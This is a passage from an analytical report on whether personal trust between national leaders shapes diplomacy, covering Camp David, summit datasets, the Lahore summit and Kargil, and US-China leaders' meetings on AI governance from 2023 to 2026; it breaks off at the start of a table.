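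On the last day of the 1978 Camp David summit, Begin was about to leave over a dispute about Jerusalem. Carter brought him signed photographs of the three leaders, each addressed by name to one of Begin's grandchildren. Begin was visibly moved, and they soon settled the dispute. At the 2000 Camp David summit, by contrast, Barak avoided negotiating alone with Arafat, even though they were staying a short walk apart.

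The idea is more modest than bonded trust and fits the Egyptian-Israeli case better, because Begin and Sadat did not have to like each other. But two summits can't show that empathy made the difference. In 1978 the main issue was a largely empty desert, which Israel could return in stages. In 2000 the leaders had to settle the status of Jerusalem and the claims of millions of refugees. Arafat had also told the Americans that a summit was premature and came reluctantly. Under those conditions, a mediator as good as Carter might have failed too.

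Mediators also make the theory harder to test. If a mediator can make up for leaders who don't show empathy, a researcher can nearly always find some empathy behind a successful summit. To reduce this problem, researchers could have people rate the empathy in a summit's early transcripts without telling them which summit it was.

### Counting summits

Case studies can't show how often meetings help, so some researchers have collected data on many meetings. Druckman and Wallensteen listed just over a hundred between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. The list runs from three days in Tehran with Stalin to about ten minutes between Obama and Putin in Brisbane. The leaders didn't meet in 30 of the 47 years that Druckman and Wallensteen count as the Cold War. From 1985 to 2014, they met at least once every year.

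Druckman and Wallensteen then compared the number of summits each year with the number of armed conflicts involving either country. After the Cold War, the leaders met more often when their countries were fighting more wars. The correlation between summits and American wars (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.77 for the year before the summits, 0.77 for the same year and 0.80 for the year after. For Russian wars, the figures were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.68. Because the correlations barely changed after the summits, they conclude that wars prompt summits and that summits do not reduce the wars.

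This is weaker evidence against summits than it sounds. The two countries never fought each other, and the presidents may not have been trying to end the wars in the data, such as the American war in Afghanistan. A brief chat at a large conference also counts as much as Reykjavik would. Druckman and Wallensteen acknowledge that they can't tell what would have happened if the leaders hadn't met. They also suggest that a summit may work slowly, by pushing officials to finish a negotiation, as happened after Reykjavik.

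Other studies find that visits do have effects, but by influencing people who are not at the meeting. Roseanne McManus's *Making it personal* (2018) examined visits between 1950 and 2007 by leaders of powerful states to countries they might protect. The visits helped deter attacks, especially when the visitor also made strongly supportive statements and the host had a defence pact with a major power. McManus and colleagues later found that only visits by the American president had this effect. Visits by vice-presidents and secretaries of state or defence made an attack more likely, perhaps because they drew attention to the president's absence.

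Meeting an American president also seems to help foreign leaders stay in power. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, estimated from American visits between 1960 and 2013 that a meeting cut a leader's risk of losing office by 50 to 70 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent. They argue that a president would not spend valuable time on a leader who was about to fall, so rivals at home take the visit as a sign that the leader is secure and decide not to challenge him.

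The effect was largest for the leaders who looked least attractive as partners. Such leaders are willing to make concessions to get a visit. In 2011, for example, Gabon voted in the United Nations Security Council for intervention in Libya, and President Ali Bongo received an invitation to the White House in return. Because these leaders gain so much from being seen at a meeting, observers can learn little about their intentions from the fact that they attend.

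None of these studies measured whether the leaders judged each other more accurately after meeting. Researchers can count visits, wars and coups from public records, but to measure accuracy they would need a leader's private estimates of a rival from before and after a meeting, as well as the rival's real plans at the time. Few archives hold all three.

### The selection problem

Summits are hard to evaluate because leaders choose when to hold them. Suppose there are 100 disputes between rivals. In 50 of them an agreement is close, and the governments have an 80 per cent chance of reaching one. In the other 50 the chance is 10 per cent. A meeting between leaders changes neither figure. Officials can tell which disputes are which, so they arrange summits in 40 of the promising ones and 10 of the others. About 33 of the 50 disputes with summits would then end in agreement, compared with 12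 of the 50 without, even though the summits had no effect.

| | Disputes | Agreements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders meet | 50 | 33 | 66% |
| Leaders don't meet | 50 | 12 | 24% |

Governments whose leaders met reach agreement nearly three times as often, although by assumption the meetings achieved nothing.

Real summits involve much of this kind of selection. In *The Diplomatic Core*, Lebovic and Saunders (2016) studied where American presidents and secretaries of state travelled between 1946 and 2010. They found that fairly stable national interests and diplomatic routine explained most of the pattern, and that presidents tended to go where the secretary had already been. When a president's visit produces a result, the secretary's earlier work may deserve much of the credit.

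An old critique of summits by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, seems to make the corresponding mistake. *Superpower Summitry and Its Perils* rates the 1955 Geneva summit as the most successful of its period because of careful planning for an agreement to withdraw foreign troops from Austria. But the foreign ministers had signed the Austrian treaty in Vienna two months before the leaders met in Geneva.

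Selection can also make summits look useless or harmful. If leaders meet because a conflict is getting worse, summit years will be bad even if the meetings help, which may explain some of what Druckman and Wallensteen found. Domestic politics can also influence whether leaders seek a meeting. Fehrs (2024), in *The Cold War Tango*, found that American and Soviet leaders' time in office and job security influenced whether they wanted a summit more than strategic or economic concerns did. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Travel to allies or adversaries*, found that American officials visited allies mainly for defence reasons, but visited adversaries for domestic political reasons.

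Cause and effect can also run in both directions. *When Heads of Government and State (HOGS) Fly* (Moyer, Meisel and colleagues, 2025) covers 78,641 foreign trips by leaders from 212 countries and territories between 1990 and 2023. Earlier studies had found that visits increase trade. Using this larger dataset, Moyer and colleagues found that trade also makes visits more likely. Good relations and friendly summits probably encourage each other in a similar way.

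Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the impressions that later events seemed to prove right or wrong and rarely quote mild opinions from summits that led to little. In December 1984 Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev, who was not yet the Soviet leader, and said that she liked him and that they could "do business together". Her remark is now remembered as an insight and Bush's remark about Putin's soul as a mistake, although each leader had spent a few hours with a clever, charming man who wanted to make a good impression.

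Researchers could partly avoid this bias by studying every meeting between two rivals over several decades, including the forgettable ones. Meetings cancelled by accident, such as when a leader fell ill, would be even more useful, because the cancellation would have nothing to do with how close the governments were to agreement. Such cases are rare, and most of the summits in this section are not among them. Singapore and Anchorage come closest to avoiding the first kind of selection, because the leaders met without waiting for their officials to expect a deal. The leaders got on well at both summits, but neither meeting settled the dispute.

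## Does trust between two leaders extend to their governments?

Trust between two leaders does not automatically become trust between their states, a difficulty known as the aggregation problem. Even when the leaders trust each other and want the same settlement, generals, officials, legislators and later leaders have to carry it out, and most of them have never met the rival. Robert Jervis writes in Jervis and colleagues that a rapprochement must take root in a wider community to last. Powerful people who stayed at home during the summit never felt the personal connection and may oppose its results.

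### Intent, integrity and capacity

A president may learn something from a long conversation about a rival's intent and integrity, two of Wheeler's three parts of trustworthiness. The conversation reveals much less about the third, the rival's capacity to deliver on promises, because that depends on people who are not at the meeting.

Wheeler uses the term "capacity vulnerability" for the risk a leader runs because a sincere counterpart may be unable to keep a promise. Sometimes the leader sees this risk because they trust the rival but doubt the rival's power at home. In other cases, two leaders trust each other, but one can't persuade a powerful domestic group, such as the army, to share that trust.

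Suppose a prime minister is 95 per cent confident that a counterpart is sincere. The deal also needs the counterpart's army, parliament and eventual successor to go along, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that the deal holds is then

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69

which passes a trust threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.9. If more meetings removed every remaining doubt about the counterpart, the figure would rise only to 0.73.

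### From Colombo to Lahore

India and Pakistan had fought three wars when both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That July their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met at a regional summit in Colombo. They shook hands stiffly and made no progress, according to *When Vajpayee defied hardliners to visit Pakistan as prime minister*, an extract on Scroll.in from a biography by Sagarika Ghose.

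In September, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York, Vajpayee gave Sharif lunch. Both men spoke Hindustani. Vajpayee joked that they could hardly have a quarrel when he was eating Sharif's sugar, which India imported from Pakistan. They agreed to reopen a bus route between Delhi and Lahore and to resume suspended talks. Wheeler dates their bond to this lunch, which he counts as their third encounter after two formal meetings. (Sharif counted differently, and at Lahore he said that they were meeting for the third time.)

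Their officials did not share the new mood. Wheeler (2009), in *I had gone to Lahore with a message of goodwill*, describes talks that October and November in which each side blamed the other for the lack of progress and India's home minister called Pakistan a "terrorist state". The two leaders kept talking by telephone. In February 1999 Sharif told Shekhar Gupta, an Indian newspaper editor, that he would welcome Vajpayee on the first bus to Lahore, having already made sure through Gupta that Vajpayee would say yes. Vajpayee accepted at once, which by Gupta's account left the Indian foreign ministry no time to hesitate.

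Vajpayee crossed the border on 20 February. The next day, against his foreign ministry's advice, he visited the Minar-e-Pakistan, a tower on the spot where the Muslim League had called for a separate state in 1940. His party had always rejected the partition of India, so the visit exposed him to criticism at home.

Officials had been stuck for months because Pakistan refused to agree on nuclear safety measures without progress on Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. At Lahore, Sharif settled for a promise to "intensify their efforts" on Kashmir. In return, he got a memorandum, reproduced in the Stimson Center's *Lahore Summit* (1999), in which both countries promised to warn each other of missile tests and nuclear accidents. Experts were to work out the details by the middle of the year.

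In at least one public sign of trouble, the heads of Pakistan's army, navy and air force refused to salute Vajpayee, a passenger on the bus recalled in Gulf News' *Both India and Pakistan have missed the bus*.

### Kargil

In early May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani soldiers and irregular fighters had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, led the operation, and preparations for it had reportedly begun before the Lahore summit. India responded with air strikes and a ground offensive, and each side threatened the other with nuclear weapons. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. In October Musharraf overthrew Sharif.

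The trust built at Lahore probably helped the attackers. Wheeler notes that after the summit India cut surveillance flights near the Line of Control and played down reports of Pakistani military activity. Confidence in Sharif was not a good reason to stop watching Musharraf. The summit was not the only reason for India's lapse, though, since both armies customarily left their highest posts in winter.

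A handful of generals, rather than the Pakistani army as a whole, made this decision and undid an agreement between two governments. According to The Wire's *The heights of folly*, the planners kept the operation from the navy, the air force and the military's own intelligence agencies.

### What did Sharif know?

If Sharif knew about the Kargil operation when he embraced Vajpayee, Vajpayee misjudged him, as Chamberlain misjudged Hitler. If the generals deceived Sharif, Vajpayee judged him correctly but overestimated his power.

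Musharraf claimed that he briefed Sharif about the Kargil operation on 29 January and 5 February, before the summit, and again on 12 March. Dawn's *Nawaz briefed on Kargil before launch of operation* reports that Gohar Ayub Khan, a member of Sharif's cabinet, also wrote that Sharif had been briefed before the launch. But the Pakistani diplomat Niaz Naik, who carried secret messages about Kashmir between Sharif and Vajpayee, said Sharif knew nothing about the operation until late April. Sharif later said that Musharraf had kept him in the dark.

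The journalist Nasim Zehra gives the most detailed account in a book based on scores of interviews. She accepts that Sharif attended three earlier briefings. But at a discussion reported by Dawn (2018), she said these covered the idea of taking one or two Indian posts and never mentioned Kargil. In March he had also approved a vague plan to "upgrade the freedom movement in Kashmir".

In *The making of the Kargil disaster*, Zehra describes the first full briefing, on 17 May, when the troops were already in place. The generals used maps that had symbols but no text and did not clearly mark the Line of Control. They told Sharif that history would remember him as the man who won Kashmir. When his foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, asked whether the plan contradicted the Lahore Declaration, Sharif replied, "can we ever take Kashmir through paperwork?"

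That night the defence secretary told Sharif that the army had crossed the Line of Control. The next day Sharif asked Musharraf on whose authority he had sent the troops. Musharraf answered that he had acted on his own responsibility and would withdraw them if Sharif ordered it, but Sharif chose to support the army.

Zehra's sources were recalling a disaster years later, and many had reason to blame someone else. But if her account is roughly right, the generals misled Sharif about the scale of the operation, and he backed it even after learning the truth. His weak position relative to the army explains some of this. Musharraf's offer may have been a bluff, and the army seized power when Sharif tried to dismiss him that October. But fear of the army doesn't explain the remark about paperwork. Sharif seems to have wanted Kashmir as well as peace with Vajpayee, and he tried to take Kashmir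 when the generals told him he could do so with little loss.

Wheeler's view of Sharif's role has varied. In 2009 he thought Sharif had probably approved the operation without knowing its extent. According to the abstract of his book's chapter on the case, *India–Pakistan, 1998–1999*, Sharif betrayed Vajpayee's trust but had some excuses. In his reply to Stein and Yarhi-Milo, Wheeler presents Sharif as unable to win his army's support. The betrayal reading damages his theory more, because it means a leader with bonded trust misread the other man's integrity as well as his capacity.

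### Why officials read a rival differently

Officials may resist a leader's new trust because they have different aims. Musharraf, for example, did not want a settlement that left Indian Kashmir in Indian hands. Officials and leaders can also draw opposite lessons from the same fact. Vajpayee thought nuclear weapons made it safe to seek peace, but Pakistani generals seem to have thought they made it safe to seize some territory because India would not dare to escalate.

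Officials who share the leader's aims may still distrust the rival because their work gives them different evidence. Yarhi-Milo argues that intelligence agencies put most of their effort into tracking weapons, which sit in known garrisons and are hard to hide. They become expert in this over the years, so when a president asks about a rival's intentions, they judge those intentions by the rival's weapons.

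By the middle of 1988, Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds about Soviet aims. American intelligence estimates of those aims did not change until about a year later. One estimate, published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

This doesn't mean leaders are better judges, because Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence people used, not who was right. Counting weapons misled the British chiefs of staff too. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before 1942. She also found some circular reasoning in the American estimates, where projections of future Soviet forces were based on assumptions about Soviet intentions and then used as evidence of those intentions.

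A leader can overrule the analysts, and they may defer to the leader's judgment. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that he had to allow for the possibility that the president understood the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better, because Carter had met him and Turner hadn't. But this deference ends when the leader leaves office. The analysts stay on under the next president, who may not share the old one's trust in the rival, as Bush's pause in 1989 showed.

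### Making an understanding last

Governments can make an understanding between leaders outlast the meeting by spreading trust to more people or by making trust less necessary.

Written commitments mostly replace trust. They let people who were not at the meeting see what the leaders promised and recognize a breach. The Lahore Declaration did not stop the Kargil operation, but it did give Sartaj Aziz a specific objection to raise at the briefing. Some of what the leaders wrote down also survived. The nuclear measures were still in place 15 years later, according to the Daily Times, although both leaders had long since lost office. (Sharif had by then returned to power.)

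An older agreement has lasted even longer. After Rajiv Gandhi visited Pakistan in the late 1980s, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992, according to The India Forum (2026). The same visit nearly produced a deal to demilitarize the Siachen glacier, but India backed out after political opposition and military advice. Leaving Siachen would have meant abandoning ground that Indian soldiers held, whereas exchanging lists requires each army to give up very little.

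Requiring officials from both governments to meet can spread trust beyond their leaders, because it gives more people experience of dealing with the other side. The friendship treaty that France and West Germany signed in 1963 required their leaders to meet at least twice a year and their foreign and defence ministers every three months. Van de Wetering notes that Wheeler sees the reconciliation between the two countries as a case in which trust between leaders became a habit and spread to the public. The two countries were already allies facing a common enemy, which must have made reconciliation easier.

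It also matters which officials are involved. The Lahore memorandum assigned work to diplomats and technical experts, but Musharraf most needed persuading. Naik said the army knew little about the secret talks on Kashmir. Secrecy protected the talks from the generals, but it also left Sharif with no visible progress to show them.

Crisis lines require little trust and do little to create it. They let enemies who both fear an accidental war explain a puzzling event before someone reacts to it. The channel the American and Chinese governments have announced for AI incidents has a similar purpose. A government can lie over such a line as easily as in person. The line's main advantage over a friendship between leaders is that the next official on duty can use it too.

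Inspections replace trust between leaders, as they did in the INF Treaty, but they may spread trust among officials. If intelligence agencies judge a rival by its weapons, they will accept a count of destroyed missiles as evidence. Gorbachev announced troop cuts in December 1988, but American estimates of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the Soviet Union had started to carry out the cuts.

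A ratification vote shows whether a leader can win the legislature's approval for a treaty before the other side has to rely on it. Ratification also makes the treaty harder for a successor to drop, but it gives opponents a chance to kill the deal. Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in June 1979, but Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still kept to most of its limits for several years, so an unratified agreement can work when both sides benefit from it.

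### Is trust between leaders needed first?

Wheeler answers the aggregation problem by arguing that theories about trust between whole societies don't explain how enemies start to trust each other. Somebody has to authorize the first agreement, and officials who assume the worst about a rival are unlikely to do it. The Lahore summit supports his argument, since the two prime ministers settled in a day and a half what their diplomats had failed to settle in months.

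Wheeler also thinks India might have saved the process by making a major concession on Kashmir after Lahore, which would have strengthened Sharif against his generals. An Indian official said during the fighting that India had not built on Lahore quickly enough. But the generals were preparing their operation before Vajpayee boarded the bus, and a concession might have convinced them that pressure worked.

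Later events between India and Pakistan suggest that fear, as well as trust between leaders, can start cooperation. In July 2001 Vajpayee met Musharraf, who now ruled Pakistan, for several hours over two days in the Indian city of Agra. They formed no bond and issued no joint declaration. The two countries came close to war in 2002 after militants attacked the Indian parliament and an army camp. In late 2003 they agreed a ceasefire along the Line of Control. In *India, Pakistan viewing each other with mutual suspicion*, Haqqani (2003) called it the first confidence-building step since Kargil that neither side had dismissed, but wrote that Indian faith in Pakistan was still shattered. The ceasefire still largely held for several years, perhaps because this time the Pakistani leader who agreed to it also commanded the army.

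## What have American and Chinese leaders agreed on AI when they met?

The presidents of the United States and China met six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and AI came up in some form each time. They have never issued a joint statement devoted to AI. After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, and chooses what to leave out.

If both readouts contain the same commitment, both leaders have accepted it in public, but a commitment in only one may be a proposal that the other leader never answered. A remark to reporters is weaker still, because the speaker can later claim to have been misunderstood.

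| Meeting | In writing | Only spoken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Official talks on AI (both governments) | | One session, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (both) | | Nothing outsiders can check |
| Busan, October 2025 | AI as a possible area of cooperation (China) | Talk about chip sales | No AI talks for almost a year |
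| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI (China) | Informal American confirmation | Talks between officials in September 2026 |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (both) | Trump's reluctance to add guardrails | Staffing of the channel still unexplained in mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call to keep AI under human control (China) | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" (United States) | No details from either side |

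### Woodside and Geneva

President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the two leaders affirmed that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI.

Two weeks before the meeting, both governments had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, in which more than two dozen governments agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause serious harm. Days before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that the leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge.

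The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* described the planned session as an opening exchange of views, and it seems to have been little more than that. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive". They complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. A week before the meeting, the United States had revoked licences that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei.

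The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China's included the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, and the ministries for science and industry. The American statement lists no defence officials on either side, although the armed forces would have to carry out any agreement about military AI. The two governments did not hold a second session while Biden was president. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the talks' results "modest".

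### Lima

Biden and Xi last met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the only limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing after a leaders' meeting.

Only Xi's half of the commitment was new, and American officials had been asking for it for at least six months. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise.

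Still, the meeting itself may have mattered more here than at Woodside. China had suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, so officials had fewer ways to settle the point without their leaders.

The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't clearly cover the AI systems that inform that decision. A president could keep full control of the decision and still order a strike because an AI system had misidentified a satellite launch as an attack. It also came without inspections, so neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. Competition over chips continued, and about two weeks after Lima the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the advanced memory that AI chips need.

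### Busan and Beijing

President Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, mainly to calm a trade war. Officials had settled the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earth exports and retaliation against American chip companies. China's official summary of the meeting listed AI as one of several areas where the countries could cooperate. Trump told reporters he and Xi had discussed chips. In December, he decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful AI chip than Washington had previously allowed.

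In May 2026 Trump became the first American president to visit China since 2017. On 17 May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, China Daily, 2026).

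The Americans were slower to commit. When Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* appeared, the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it. The leaders signed nothing on AI guardrails in Beijing, and by September the chips that Washington had licensed for China still hadn't been shipped, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

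Biden and Xi had agreed to a similar dialogue in 2023, but it had lapsed by the time Trump and Xi revived the idea. Two governments that distrust each other don't restart talks automatically, so the May meeting probably deserves some credit for the revival.

Decisions that look impulsive at these events may have been planned. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was missing from the first list of business leaders travelling to Beijing, then boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. An account published by Fudan University in Shanghai cites Chinese media reports, based on unnamed Nvidia sources, that the company had arranged this two days earlier.

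### What officials prepared for Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The weekend before, Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams discussed AI as part of their trade consultations. This was the countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, though Fortune's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called it the first between the two countries.

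Bessent concentrated on one proposal at those talks, a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Americans had suggested using it for incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). So the main AI result of the Washington summit was already under discussion before Trump and Xi met.

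The summit may still have mattered, since officials often agree on things because their leaders are about to meet, as Bush's officials did before Malta. But the state dinner is a poor explanation for a proposal that Bessent had taken to the Chinese several days earlier.

### Two accounts of the same visit

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on Saturday. The American and Chinese texts are so similar that officials had probably agreed on most of the wording.

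| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | AI |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | The same |

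The channel is the firmest result of the Trump–Xi meetings on AI, because both governments committed to it in nearly the same words. But neither text defines an incident or specifies what a government would have to disclose. At the preparatory talks, the Americans had proposed that the standard be a threat to national security. Either the Chinese didn't accept it or both sides left the question for later.

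The Chinese text also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The plan doesn't mention AI, but it would involve the officers who were missing from the talks in Geneva.

Each government also reported agreements that the other's text doesn't confirm. The most harmless example is the name "super intelligence" for AI. Trump had already told the United Nations that week that American documents would use it. After dinner with Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name and that everyone there had agreed, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). By the end of Friday, the White House was describing this as an agreement between the two countries. Xi may have just been polite, as China still called the technology AI in its own text and in its November readout.

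Something similar happened on the Chinese side. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that in China's readout of the talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. By Saturday, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was describing Xi's suggestion as something both leaders had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang also said both leaders had said that their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" on AI. The American passage on AI contains nothing like this, and it is hard to imagine the Trump administration writing such a line while restricting chip exports.

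Neither government was necessarily lying. People leave friendly conversations with different ideas of what the other accepted, particularly when they talk through interpreters, so the matching sentences about the channel deserve much more weight than either side's description of the mood.

### The follow-up planned for November

Bessent set out what he expected from the Shenzhen meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the United States and China would keep competing but had to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover methods of testing advanced models and the direct channel for alerts. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping the technology under the control of human judgment.

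A week later, the channel was still mostly a plan. Public statements did not include details of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange was held as a separate session. Neither China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of what Bessent told CNBC afterwards mentions one. The governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, since The Korea Times had already interpreted the September wording as a reference to Shenzhen. If so, a few minutes of talk between the two presidents replaced a meeting at which specialists might have compared testing methods.

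### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article reports a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but no joint decision on AI.

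The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. Xinhua's readout contains only Xi's general call for human control of AI and no agreement about military decisions.

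Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. At first he said humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the last wording would allow it because a human had begun the operation, but the first might not.

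The narrower version may not require much of the United States either, because Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Trump and Xi may have discussed military AI specifically, and Beijing then chose not to publish it. Or Xi may have made his general point about human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have described this as a military agreement. In that case, China has accepted no new military limit. Bessent's speech nine days before the meeting gives the second explanation some support, because he was already talking about human judgment in general terms. But the military version seems to have appeared only after the meeting, so it may have come from the leaders' conversation.

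The Shenzhen claim is broader than the Lima agreement but much less well established. Both governments put the Lima promise in writing, and it covered only nuclear weapons. The claim that they made a promise in Shenzhen about all military decisions comes from a television interview with one American official, the Treasury secretary, who has no authority over the armed forces.

### "Joint guardrails" and global rules

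Trump said after the Shenzhen talks that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 column *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" rather than "joint" guardrails, and also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Outsiders have no text to consult, so they can't be sure even which phrase the leaders agreed on.

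On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

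Trump's two statements are compatible, because a government can accept a few rules with its main rival while refusing rules that an international body would write and enforce. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had made roughly this distinction in September. He wrote that the United States was willing to talk, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in the article on the dialogue and incident channel.

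In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails of any kind because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. His remark in Shenzhen could therefore reflect a real change of mind, perhaps even one that Xi brought about, or it could be a pleasantry after a meeting. An actual guardrail, with a description of what it forbids, would settle the question.

### Friendship and competition in the same weeks

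Both sides stressed the leaders' personal relationship. Trump called the Washington meeting "one of Friendship, Strength, and Success", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), which found more pomp than substance in the visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted Trump's unusual warmth. Wang Yi called the leaders' respectful and sincere dealings the most valuable strategic asset in U.S.-China relations.

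Their governments still kept competing. Berkowitz noted in September that Trump had said beating China was what mattered most in the AI race. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. But both leaders had rejected recent calls from people in the American tech industry to slow AI development.

On Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. It also restricted overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump's warmth towards Xi did not prevent the new restrictions or delay them until after the meeting.

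China, too, was trying to depend less on the other country. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

Bessent saw no contradiction between competing and keeping humans involved in military operations. That view is reasonable, because two governments can compete to build the best AI and still both want to avoid an unintended war. Chip controls are therefore weak evidence about whether either government would use the incident channel honestly, but much better evidence against Wang's claim that both leaders wanted their countries to stop guarding against each other.

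### Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in mid-December. By July, American planners were already treating the summit partly as a "backdrop" for their meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026).

The known unfinished business is on trade, where the two governments still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the group. If they announce one, the first thing to check is whether it appears in both governments' readouts.

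## Could trust between American and Chinese leaders reduce AI risk?

Trust between the American and Chinese presidents could probably reduce AI risk a little, mostly by getting officials to talk and by making each leader slower to retaliate in an emergency. It can do much less to stop either country from building dangerous systems, since neither leader can see inside the other's laboratories. People often discuss five different tasks as if they were one:

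| Task | Trust in a person | Shared interest | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
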